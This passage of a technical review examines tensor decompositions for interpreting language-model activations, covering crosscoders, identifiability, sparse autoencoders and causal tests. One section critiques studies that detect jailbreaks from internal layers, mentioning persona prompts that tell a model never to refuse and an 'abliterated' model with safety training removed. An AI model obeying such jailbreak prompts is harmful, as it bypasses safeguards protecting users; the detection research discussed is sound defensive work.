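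A latent can have large decoder vectors at every layer without representing one feature throughout the model. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) point out in *fmxcoders* that the training loss scores each layer separately, so nothing pushes a latent to represent the same feature at two layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. To measure how many layers a latent drew on, they removed one layer's input at a time and recorded how much the latent's strength changed. On a scale from 1 to 8, latents averaged about 2 by this measure, but above 7 when it was calculated from the sizes of their decoder vectors instead.

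This makes decoder sizes weak evidence for persistent features. It does not prove that the features exist at only two layers, because the crosscoder can detect a feature present at all eight by reading just one or two. Decoder sizes call for the same caution in cross-layer transcoders, where a feature reads from one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features in two such models had more than 80% of their decoder norm in later layers. The cosines between a latent's decoder vectors at different layers would be a better test of the CP assumption.

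Demou and colleagues also built crosscoders whose weights share structure across layers, using a tensor decomposition more flexible than CP. With about the same number of parameters, these reduced the reconstruction error by 25–50%. For Gemma2-2B, the average score of the latents as text classifiers rose from 51 to 82 out of 100. These results suggest that dictionaries for different layers have a lot in common. However, latents drew on more layers only when the researchers also hid random layers during training, and the classification score then fell to 73. The improvement in classification therefore did not depend on latents drawing on more layers. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

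### Shared subspaces and separate parts

In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (June 2026), Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues compressed several language models with Tucker and Tensor Train decompositions and found that these did no better than matrix methods at the same level of compression. They argue that this is because tensor decompositions share subspaces across a mode, while the representations that models learn are more varied than this sharing assumes.

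Their most relevant test used GPT-OSS-20B, a model in which each layer has many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. The researchers stacked the experts' weights into a tensor. Describing the experts as mixtures of a smaller set gave worse results than keeping them all distinct, even when the storage this saved was used for the other modes. The test covered one model, and the study examined weights, so it did not test whether CP fits activations. In some of the other experiments, the researchers reshaped an ordinary weight matrix into a tensor with 12 modes that had no natural meaning, so a poor fit there is weak evidence that a layer × token × feature tensor would also fit poorly.

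Small transformers provide more encouraging evidence. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained them on sequences generated by five hidden processes, with each token encoding one combination of the five outputs. Predicting the next token requires tracking the state of every process. This would take 242 dimensions if all combinations of states were represented jointly, but only 10 if each process were represented separately, in two dimensions each. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and the processes occupied perpendicular subspaces. Early in training, the models tended to represent the processes separately even when they were not fully separable and doing so made predictions worse.

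These experiments support the idea that activations can be a sum of a few separate parts, an assumption CP shares with PCA, SAEs and most other methods in this field. But "factored" has a different meaning here than in CP. Each part is a two-dimensional subspace, and the states of a process form a complicated pattern within it. A block of directions would represent such a part better than a single component, and any split of the block into two directions could be arbitrary. A prompt × token × feature decomposition would also require each process to follow the same course in every sequence, but these processes were random.

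## What has been found in artificial networks

Few studies have applied CP or a related decomposition to the activations of artificial networks. CP found the true components of a simulated network whose activity had the CP form by design. In trained language models, CP components have helped to detect harmful prompts, but components can help with detection even if they are not the true ones.

### A network with known components

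Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales*, tested CP on a simulated linear network in which two inputs drove 50 neurons. Each input had a time course, a fixed set of connection strengths to the neurons, and a gain that changed from trial to trial. Apart from noise, the activity of neuron *n* at time *t* on trial *k* was therefore

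$$x_{ntk}=\sum_{r=1}^{2} w_{nr}\,s_{tr}\,g_{kr}$$

where *w* holds the connection strengths, *s* the time courses and *g* the gains. This is a CP decomposition with two components. CP recovered the network's parameters, whereas PCA and ICA on the unfoldings did not. PCA was bound to fail unless the true factors happened to be perpendicular.

The simulated network satisfies the trilinear assumption by construction, so the simulation shows that an algorithm can find the right components when they exist, but not that trained networks have them.

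Williams and colleagues analyzed a recurrent network, which updates the same neurons at every time step, while it learned a task. A single component summarized how the network's activity changed over training. This result did not depend on the uniqueness of CP, because with one component the matrix *G* is a single number, so even a matrix factorization leaves only the scale undetermined. A single component can also be a blend of several true ones.

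### Rank and the quality of training

The earliest work on image classifiers did not use CP. Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, factorized a network's input images together with the activations of its layers. For a network with two convolutional layers, the model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} D\\ A_0\\ A_1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix} P\\ O_0\\ O_1\end{pmatrix}F^{\top}$$

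*D* holds the pixels, *A*₀ and *A*₁ hold the two layers' activations, and each column stands for one image. All the factors are non-negative. The pixels and the two layers have separate factors, *P*, *O*₀ and *O*₁, but they share *F*, which holds one set of scores for each image. So a component might link a round shape in the images to the neurons that respond to it in each layer.

Saini and Papalexakis trained a network on different amounts of data from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fitted between 10 and 50 components to its activations. Test accuracy rose from 83% with a quarter of the data to 95% with all of it. The factorization error also rose, at every number of components, so the activations of the better networks were harder to compress. Training on only some of the digits had a similar effect to training on less data. A network trained only on zeros had an accuracy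 of 9%, and its activations were easy to compress. Saini and Papalexakis concluded that poorer training goes with a lower rank.

In the follow-up *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, Saini and Papalexakis reported the same pattern for four larger families of image classifiers. They also found that the factorization error, which can be computed without labels, followed the test loss during training, and they suggested using this error to decide when to stop training.

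Part of this finding could be an effect of scale. Doubling all of a network's activations doubles the error in fitting them, even though their structure stays the same. The 2018 papers compare root-mean-square errors and don't describe rescaling the activations. If better-trained networks have larger activations, their errors would be higher for that reason alone. Dividing each error by the overall magnitude of the activations would remove this effect.

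The error does not indicate whether the components are identifiable, because the stacked equation is an ordinary matrix factorization, and any *G* that keeps the factors non-negative gives different components with the same error. Saini and Papalexakis describe their model as a proof of concept that does not use higher-order structure, and their follow-up mentions preliminary PARAFAC2 results that agreed with it. PARAFAC2 would suit these networks because their layers differ in size.

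### Detecting jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) used CP to look for differences between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. They studied GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a form of recurrence.

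For each of six layers per model, they stacked the activations into a token × feature × prompt tensor, with 240 prompts for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2, and decomposed each tensor separately. The prompt factors gave each prompt one number per component, and four standard classifiers used these numbers to predict which prompts were jailbreaks.

These are some of the scores for GPT-J. The F1 score combines the share of jailbreaks that a classifier detects with the share of the prompts it flags that are jailbreaks, and 100 is perfect. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with a flat boundary.

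| Layer | Attention output, random forest | Attention output, linear SVM | Layer output, random forest | Layer output, linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.5 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| 15 | 90.0 | 77.1 | 69.6 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| 26 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| 27 | 90.1 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 93.3 |

For Mamba-2, the best scores came from the middle layers. In those layers, the output of the mixer (which plays the role of attention) gave scores between 90.5 and 94.2 with all four classifiers.

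Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that attention outputs separate the prompts better than layer outputs do. Most of the GPT-J results support this, but at layer 27 the layer output did better with every classifier. The advantage of Mamba-2's mixer also disappeared at layer 62.

Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. If half the prompts were jailbreaks, a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 67, about the same as the random forest achieved on the output of layer 4. The linear SVM scored 77.1 on the attention output at all six layers, which is odd. It may have relied on something that doesn't change with depth, such as prompt length, or it may have flagged nearly every prompt, which would give 77.1 if about 63% of them were jailbreaks. The paper reports neither the proportion of jailbreaks nor the score of a classifier that uses only prompt length.

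The researchers tested the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, but they had already fitted CP to all the prompts, so the test prompts had helped to determine the components. This is less serious than it would be for a supervised method, because CP did not use the labels. Still, the test does not measure how well a detector would handle prompts that did not exist when its components were fitted. A stricter test would fit the token and feature factors to the training prompts only, then find each test prompt's numbers by regressing its activations on those fixed patterns.

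Kadali and Papalexakis call their earlier study preliminary and ask for larger data sets and more models. Their 2026 study, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, extended the analysis to eight models: three base models, three trained to follow instructions, a Mamba-2 model, and an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, a version with its safety training removed. They fitted 20 components at every layer and again found high F1 scores in all the models.

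In that study, jailbreaks became easy to separate from ordinary prompts at early layers. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier GPT-J results, in which the outputs of layers 4 and 5 scored between 52.9 and 70.1. The network is the same, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the chosen rank or the fitting.

### Why accuracy does not test identifiability

Suppose a detector works well on new prompts of matched length. The components could still be wrong. Let *b*ₖ be the list of numbers that the prompt factors give to prompt *k*. A linear classifier multiplies this list by a list of weights *w*, and compares the result with a threshold. For any invertible matrix *G*,

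$$w^{\top}b_k=(G^{-\top}w)^{\top}(G\,b_k)$$

so a classifier that receives the mixtures *Gb*ₖ can make exactly the same predictions by changing its weights. With 20 components, *G* contains 400 numbers, and every invertible choice of them allows the same accuracy. The accuracy depends only on the space that the 20 prompt factors span. CP's uniqueness picks out particular vectors in that space, and a linear classifier has no use for this information.

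To detect formal French, a classifier could add the strengths *z*₁ and *z*₂ of the features "French text" and "formal text" and flag high totals. PCA's first component in the earlier example already measures that total, so it would be enough on its own. This blend would look better than either true feature if the components were judged one at a time.

The equivalence is exact for classifiers trained without a penalty on large weights. Most software adds such a penalty, which makes the result depend somewhat on how *G* stretches the space.

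To classify a new prompt, the jailbreak detector in Kadali and Papalexakis's 2026 study projects an activation vector at each layer onto factors from the CP fit. This projection mixes the strengths of any components whose factors are not perpendicular, but the classifier can still work because the researchers trained it on numbers mixed in the same way.

#### Random forests

Random forests depend on the choice of components, because each decision in a tree compares one component's value with a threshold. At layer 16 of GPT-J, the forest scored 92.5 on the attention output, while an SVM with a curved boundary scored 77.1. This difference might mean that jailbreaks stand out along individual components.

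A simpler explanation is that the components differ in scale. The curved SVM measures distances between prompts, so one component with very large entries can dominate those distances, whereas rescaling a component doesn't affect a forest. To separate the two explanations, one could give every component the same variance, rotate the components at random and retrain the forest. If the score fell, the original components would align with the jailbreak label better than random mixtures do. Other methods that pick out particular directions, such as ICA, might pass the same test with different components.

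#### A detector without unique components

A Tucker decomposition can also produce a good detector, although its factors are not unique. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, used one to detect false answers in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On four question-answering benchmarks, their method improved on recent detectors. It works as follows:

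1. For each answer, summarize every coordinate over the tokens, at each of nine middle layers. The summaries are the largest value, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next.
2. Rescale the summaries so that a few extreme values do not dominate.
3. For each kind of summary, find the principal directions of the layer mode and of the feature mode, and express each answer in these directions.
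4. Give the resulting 896 numbers to a random forest.

The directions in step 3 are principal components, which are perpendicular by construction, and any rotation of them would retain the same amount of the data. So a tensor-based detector's success is not evidence that its components are identifiable. The jailbreak studies did not compare CP with PCA on the same prompts, so they can't show that CP's uniqueness contributed to detection.

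Sharma and colleagues tested more carefully. They learned the rescaling from the training answers only, and they kept all ten answers to each question on the same side of the split after finding that detectors score too well when a question appears on both sides. Jailbreaks may have a similar problem, because many are variations on a few popular templates and a random split can put versions of one template on both sides.

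They also measured how well a detector ranks different answers to the same question. A detector that only recognizes difficult questions can look accurate overall, but it scores 50% on this measure, which is chance level. The equivalent for jailbreaks would compare prompts that make the same request with and without the jailbreak wording, ideally at the same length.

Summarizing over tokens removes the need for padding, but sequence length can still affect the results. The largest of 60 values tends to be higher than the largest of 10, even if all the values come from the same distribution. The percentiles are less sensitive to length.

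### Skipping layers

In the 2026 jailbreak study, Kadali and Papalexakis also used the detector to intervene while the abliterated Llama model was answering. They took the factors from the instruction-following version of the model, scored each layer for every new prompt, and skipped any layer whose estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 0.7. In a second version of the intervention, they skipped only the attention step of those layers.

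| | Jailbreaks stopped | Ordinary prompts answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping whole layers | 78 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Skipping attention only | 61 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

Changing the computation changed the model's behavior, but part of that effect may be garbled output. The researchers counted a jailbreak as stopped if the model refused, gave a harmless answer, or produced truncated, repetitive or incoherent text, and they do not report how many of the 78 fell into each group. Skipping several layers of a model can easily garble its output, whatever those layers represent.

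A much cruder filter that flagged 78% of jailbreaks and 6% of ordinary prompts, and printed nonsense whenever it flagged one, would produce exactly the numbers in the first row of the table. The 94 normal answers do not show that skipping layers is harmless, because ordinary prompts probably triggered few skips. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the jailbreak prompts would show whether the choice of layers mattered. The study also does not report how often the jailbreaks succeed on the unchanged model, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

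Even with these controls, the experiment would test whole layers rather than individual components. Skipping a layer removes everything it would have added to the residual stream, including whatever the 20 components do not describe. Testing a component would require changing the activations only along its direction.

Skipping a whole layer removes both its attention and feed-forward steps, so it would be expected to do more damage than removing attention alone. The comparison between the two rows is therefore similarly limited as evidence for Kadali and Papalexakis's suggestion that layer outputs capture more of the computation behind jailbreaks than attention does.

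The test prompts came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, although the researchers kept the two sets separate. All were written instructions, such as demands to adopt a persona that never refuses. The researchers did not test algorithmically optimized attacks. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona prompts that repeated their instructions throughout.

Kadali and Papalexakis say that they do not take a layer's ability to separate the prompts as evidence that the layer causes jailbreaks. But they also conclude that jailbreak behavior is "rooted in identifiable internal structures", which goes further than their experiment does. They use "identifiable" in the everyday sense of "detectable".

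### The word "human"

Wang and colleagues have the strongest case for unique components, in a study of the single word "human". They collected sentences containing the word from books in Project Gutenberg, an online library of older texts, and ran each one through BERT, an early transformer language model, keeping the word's 768-coordinate vector at the final layer. They then grouped the sentences by genre (science or fiction) and by period, mostly in steps of 20 years from 1800, and computed a covariance matrix for each group. Decomposing the stack of matrices gave ten directions and the variance along each direction in every group.

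Most of the directions varied in only one genre. Two appeared in both:

- **Component 4** contrasts sentences that treat human nature as unknown with sentences that make routine assertions about it. It was prominent in fiction before it was in science.
- **Component 6** contrasts humans as natural objects, mentioned alongside geography and geology, with humans as members of society who have rights and relationships. It was prominent first in science and later in fiction.

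One work from 1859 stood out on component 6, an article by the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley about Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which had appeared the month before. Wang and colleagues interpreted the two components as a debate that began in fiction, moved to science and then returned to fiction.

They also ran PCA on the science sentences, the fiction sentences and all the sentences together. No principal component matched either direction in angle, in variance within each group or in its highest-scoring sentences. The new method therefore gives a different result from PCA, as one would expect if the true directions are not perpendicular, but this comparison does not show which result is right.

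Uniqueness is plausible here, because ten directions in 768 dimensions can easily be linearly independent. The remaining condition is that no two directions have proportional variances across the groups, and some single-genre directions may come close to violating it. Suppose two directions vary only in fiction, over six periods. One has constant variance, while the other's variance is 20% above average in the first period, 20% below in the last and average in between. Their variance profiles would have a cosine similarity of 0.993, so a little sampling error could mix the two directions. Components 4 and 6 are probably safer, since their variances follow more distinctive patterns over time and genre.

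The evidence for the historical interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the decomposition. The researchers named the components by reading the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences, and the Huxley article is a single striking case. They note that books for children and young adults are common among the highest-scoring works, so a change in the collection's mix of books could also have contributed to the pattern.

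Researchers commonly name components by reading their highest-scoring examples. *Every Response Counts*, a 2026 paper on groups of cooperating language models, proposes doing this with PARAFAC2 by finding the agents and runs where a component is strongest, then reading the reasoning steps with the largest weights. But this may not distinguish a true component from a blend, because the top examples of a blend can look just as coherent. For example, the sum of "French text" and "formal text" components is highest for formal French documents, and a reader would readily name the blend after them.

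Wang and colleagues use BERT to study texts. The directions they found describe how the vectors for one word vary across a collection of books, but they did not test whether BERT uses those directions to compute anything. They say the method's main limitations are the choice of rank and its speed on large data.

### A small literature

In their August 2026 survey of tensor methods for language models, Tarasov and colleagues rank interpretability as the least developed of seven areas apart from tokenization. They discuss three substantial contributions, and none of them fits CP to activations:

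- **Bilinear MLPs** are feed-forward layers without the usual element-wise nonlinearity. A three-way tensor of weights describes such a layer exactly, so researchers can analyze it without recording any activations.
- **PolySAE** is an SAE that adds terms for pairs and triples of latents to its reconstruction. This should help it tell a compound concept from two concepts that merely occur together. A tensor factorization keeps the cost down to about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 Small.
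- **TensorLens** writes everything a transformer does to a particular input as one four-way tensor, with two token modes and two feature modes.

Demou and colleagues built crosscoders that also apply a tensor decomposition to weights. Their main version uses a tensor ring, which computes each weight from a product of three matrices. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighboring matrices changes the factors but leaves the weights the same, so the factors are not unique. This does not affect the researchers' interpretations, because they interpret the crosscoder's latents and never the tensor factors. Their crosscoders had 3 to 13 times as many coherent latents as standard ones, as rated by a language model. The decomposition helped by limiting what the crosscoder could learn, which does not require identifiable factors.

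Work on CP may be lacking partly because the field had moved on from related methods. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that PCA and non-negative matrix factorization were no longer the main ways to decompose language models. SAEs and their variants have received far more attention.

The evidence comes from few sources, and Evangelos Papalexakis is an author of both jailbreak studies and both 2018 papers on image classifiers. The language models in the CP studies have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Neither jailbreak study reports whether fitting CP again from a different random start, or to different prompts, would give the same components.

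## How to test whether a component is an internal feature

Even a tensor of random numbers can have unique components, so uniqueness does not show that a network uses a component in its computation. Showing this requires evidence from outside the decomposition.

### Uniqueness and use

Supporters of CP can reasonably reply that uniqueness makes components easier to test. If the activations follow the CP model, no other set of components of the same size fits them equally well, so an experiment can count for or against that set. By contrast, an analyst who finds that a principal component affects a network's output cannot exclude that some rotation of the principal components would match the network better.

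This advantage depends on the activations following the model, which is doubtful for features whose directions change with depth. Even a perfect fit would not show that the network uses a feature. Suppose the features are *a*₁ = (1, 0) for French text and *a*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for formal text, and the next layer computes only *x* − 0.75*y* from an activation vector (*x*, *y*). This equals the strength of the French feature, so formality has no effect on the output, although it is just as identifiable. If the next layer computed 1.25*y* instead, only formality would affect the output. The activations entering the layer are the same in both networks, so no decomposition of them can distinguish the two.

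### Planted features

An analyst can test a method by adding a known component, with a chosen direction, layer profile and per-prompt strengths, to a recorded activation tensor. The analyst then reruns the whole analysis, including the preprocessing and the choice of rank. If a recovered component has high cosine similarity to the planted one in every mode, the method can find a component of that size among real activations. If not, there is little reason to trust other components of similar size.

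Components still need this check when the decomposition fits well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on them with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each vector, recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK, a similar SAE that lets the number of active latents vary between vectors, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

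Tests with planted features favor methods whose assumptions match those features. CP assumes that each component has one direction and one layer profile, so planting features of that form favors CP. Planting a feature whose direction changes across layers would show how CP represents features that violate this assumption.

Training a small network on a task with known structure is a harder test, because the features arise through training. But the network may solve the task in a way its designers did not expect, so a component that doesn't match their solution is not necessarily wrong.

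### New prompts and other tensors

Restarts and split halves can show that a component does not depend on the starting point or the sample. Testing the component on a different kind of text is more demanding. An analyst who fitted the decomposition to activations from novels can keep the layer and feature factors fixed, estimate the components' strengths on news articles, and check whether the supposed French component still separates French from English.

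Another test is whether a direction found in a layer × prompt × feature tensor also appears in a stack of covariance matrices from a layer where it is strong. The first analysis assumes that directions stay fixed across layers, and the second assumes that strengths are uncorrelated within each context, so an artefact of one assumption is unlikely to recur under the other. If each analysis returned 20 random directions in 768 dimensions, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of the 400 pairs had a cosine above 0.15. Real activations concentrate in fewer dimensions, so a fairer baseline draws the random directions from a distribution with the activations' covariance.

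Agreement can still come from something both tensors share, such as massive activations. A real feature can fail the test because it violates one of the two assumptions. Directions that don't affect the rest of the network can be just as reproducible as those that do.

### Randomly initialized networks

When a transformer with random weights processes real text, its activations still differ from word to word. SAEs trained on these activations can produce latents with plausible automatic descriptions, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) concludes that the usual automated scores do not separate random transformers from trained ones.

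To apply this control to CP, the analyst runs the same prompts through several randomly initialized copies of the model and repeats the analysis. The analyst then compares prompt factors across networks, which is possible because the prompts are the same. Feature factors cannot be compared this way because each network has its own coordinates. If a component of the trained network has nearly the same prompt factor as a component of a random one, the text and the architecture are enough to explain that pattern across prompts.

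A component with no counterpart in randomly initialised copies of the model probably depends at least partly on training, but it may still be an artefact. For example, massive activations may be absent from the random copies, in which case every component they distort would pass this test. A component that fails may still matter, because a trained model can use information about word identity that a random one also encodes.

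Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. In their baselines, they fixed either the latents' directions or the patterns of input that activate them at random values, or let the directions move only a little from a random start. On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
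| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are a reason for caution about the measures, but one of the baselines was less constrained than "random" implies. Its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. For CP, the strictest equivalent would fix the feature factors at random directions, refit the other factors, and measure how much worse the components score.

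### Removing or amplifying a component

The most direct test of use is to change a component inside the running network and compare the output with a prediction made beforehand. How the analyst removes the component matters. A formal French text in the example has both strengths equal to 1, so its activation vector is *a*₁ + *a*₂ = (1.6, 0.8):

| Removed from the vector | Remaining vector | French strength | Formality |
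|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| The French component, 1 × *a*₁ | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| Everything along *a*₁ | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Everything along the first principal component | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the component itself removes only the French feature. Projecting out the direction *a*₁, a common shortcut, also removes the part of the formality feature that points the same way. This drives the French strength below zero. Removing the first principal component removes both features.

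The last row also shows why a large effect is weak evidence. An analyst who had named the principal component "French" would see the output become less French, as predicted. The prediction also has to specify what should stay the same, in this case formality.

Two controls make the result more informative. Removing random directions of the same size shows the effect of disturbance alone. Removing mixtures of the components, such as their sum and difference, tests whether the particular directions that CP selected matter. The mixtures span the same plane as the components, so anything that depends only on the plane will be the same for both. If removing each original component changes one behavior and removing each mixture changes both, the network's behavior depends on the directions themselves. The jailbreak studies could not test this because they skipped layers or attention steps instead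 of changing components.

Negative results are harder to interpret. A later layer may recover the same information from other tokens, so a component can be in use even if removing it has little effect. Amplifying a component can have an effect even if the network doesn't use it, because amplification can push activations outside the range the network normally handles.

#### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) ran tests of this kind on a matrix method in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They recorded neuron activations inside a feed-forward layer (MLP) and factorized the neuron × token matrix as *ZY*. Each column of *Z* represents a group of neurons, with all but the largest entries set to zero. *Y* gives each group's strength at each token, which cannot be negative.

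One way to test a component is to amplify it while the model continues the prompt "I think that", then have another model rate how well the text expresses the component's concept and how fluent it is. In this test on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the components steered the text better than SAE latents did. They often did as well as or better than steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept, although that method uses labeled examples.

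This test is partly circular for the later layers because the researchers described each component by the words it promotes most, then checked whether amplifying it produced text about those words. The same circularity affects the other methods in the comparison, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than their scores. The researchers also kept the best result for each component from 14 combinations of strength and sign.

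Their experiment on days of the week tests sharper predictions. In GPT-2 Large, they amplified the neurons that all seven weekday components shared, and the scores of all seven day names rose by 4.7 to 6.0. When they amplified the neurons that belonged to only one day, that day's score rose in all seven cases, by 0.5 to 4.5, and the scores of the other days fell in 40 of 42 cases. If a component were a blend of Monday and Tuesday, amplifying its neurons would raise both scores.

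None of this required a unique decomposition. Shafran and colleagues note that different starting values may lead to different solutions, and they did not compare starting methods rigorously. Uniqueness and causal effects therefore need separate tests, since neither establishes the other.

### Reading the weights

A component that the network uses should also have a role in its weights. In most feed-forward layers, a nonlinear function applied to every neuron makes this hard to trace. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, in which each hidden neuron instead multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Output *o* of such a layer is

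$$y_o=\sum_h p_{oh}\,(w_h^{\top}x)(v_h^{\top}x)=\sum_{i,j}t_{oij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad t_{oij}=\sum_h p_{oh}\,w_{hi}\,v_{hj}$$

where *w*ₕ and *v*ₕ are the input weights of neuron *h*, and *p*ₒₕ is its output weight. The three-way tensor *t* comes with a CP decomposition, in which each component is a neuron. If that decomposition is unique, CP simply returns the neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things. So even exact, unique components of a network's own weights can be poor units for interpretation.

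Pearce and colleagues mostly used a different decomposition. They chose an output direction, such as the one for the digit 5, and summed the tensor's slices, weighted by the entries of that direction. They made the resulting matrix *Q* symmetric, which doesn't change the output *x*ᵀ*Qx*, and computed its eigenvectors. In image classifiers, only a few eigenvalues were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

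Another test used a case with a known answer, in which a network had learned to label images by their similarity to one picture of a 1 or to its negative. The weights had one dominant eigenvector, which matched the target and was enough to do the task. In a digit classifier, patterns calculated from the weights alone made the network misread images more often than scrambled versions did.

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, which Pearce and colleagues acknowledge may limit their interpretability. For example, if an output equals the squared dot product with *a*₁ plus the squared dot product with *a*₂, then *Q* is the covariance matrix from the PCA example, and its eigenvectors are again the sum and difference of *a*₁ and *a*₂. If a second output weighted the two squares differently, we could use the two-slice argument to recover *a*₁ and *a*₂.

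The weights give an exact prediction for a component found in the activations. If the component has feature factor *c* and strength *s*, subtracting it from the layer's input lowers the output by

$$2s\,c^{\top}Qx-s^2\,c^{\top}Qc$$

An analyst can compare this reduction with the reductions for random directions of the same size. A large value means that the layer responds to the component, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the result or whether the component is a single feature or a blend.

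For language models, the method needs meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from SAEs. In a small bilinear transformer, they used two eigenvectors to approximate a latent they call "not-good", which responds to negations. The approximation had a correlation with the latent of 0.66 overall and 0.76 over inputs where the latent was active. They say they cherry-picked this example. Most current language models keep a nonlinear function in their feed-forward layers, so no three-way tensor describes those layers exactly.

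### How sparse autoencoders compare

Researchers have studied identifiability much more closely for SAEs than for CP components of activations. An SAE factorizes a matrix, so its identifiability has to come from sparsity instead of the third mode that CP relies on.

#### Recovery theorems

*Position* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) adapts a uniqueness theorem from earlier work on sparse dictionaries. The theorem assumes that each activation vector is an exact combination of at most *k* directions, and that no two different combinations of this size give the same vector. The second assumption means that the dictionary's k-rank, as defined for Kruskal's theorem, is at least 2*k*. With suitable data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reproduce every vector exactly are the same, up to the order and scaling of their directions.

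The catch is the amount of data. For a dictionary of *m* directions, the theorem uses

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

vectors. With 16 directions and 3 active at a time, that is 940,800. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 in a simulation of this size, and a TopK SAE still matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. With 16,384 directions and 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. The theorem therefore gives a reason why sparsity can make directions identifiable, but no guarantee for an SAE trained on a language model, which also never reproduces its data exactly.

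*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) requires less data but assumes more about the features. Each vector must contain only a few features, with non-negative strengths that are not too small. Different features must point in nearly perpendicular directions and rarely occur together. Under these conditions the directions are approximately identifiable, except that another valid dictionary may split one of them into several. The paper also proves that a simplified training method finds the features if their directions are random and the SAE is wide enough.

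The limit on co-occurrence is the least plausible condition for language. Among the vectors that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. For 16,384 features, 1/√*n* is 0.8%. A "French names" feature would violate the limit, because most French names probably appear in French text. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the share approached the limit of 6.25%.

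According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), much of the theory assumes, as the CP theorems do, that a particular process generated the data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn in practice allow unique sparse strengths.

#### Agreement between training runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights often learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input and the output directions. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these latents had good descriptions, so a latent that is easy to describe may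 still not appear in another run.

Later work found more agreement. Song and colleagues measured the average cosine between paired latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs and counted how often each latent reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7.

| Study | Model | Latents | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared |
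| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average cosine of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% chance of reappearing |

Part of the difference comes from dictionary size, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows. Song and colleagues also tuned each type of SAE for agreement, and they recorded the residual stream instead of the output of a feed-forward layer. Agreement also depends on how often a latent activates. In their TopK SAE, the rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, and the most common had 0.96.

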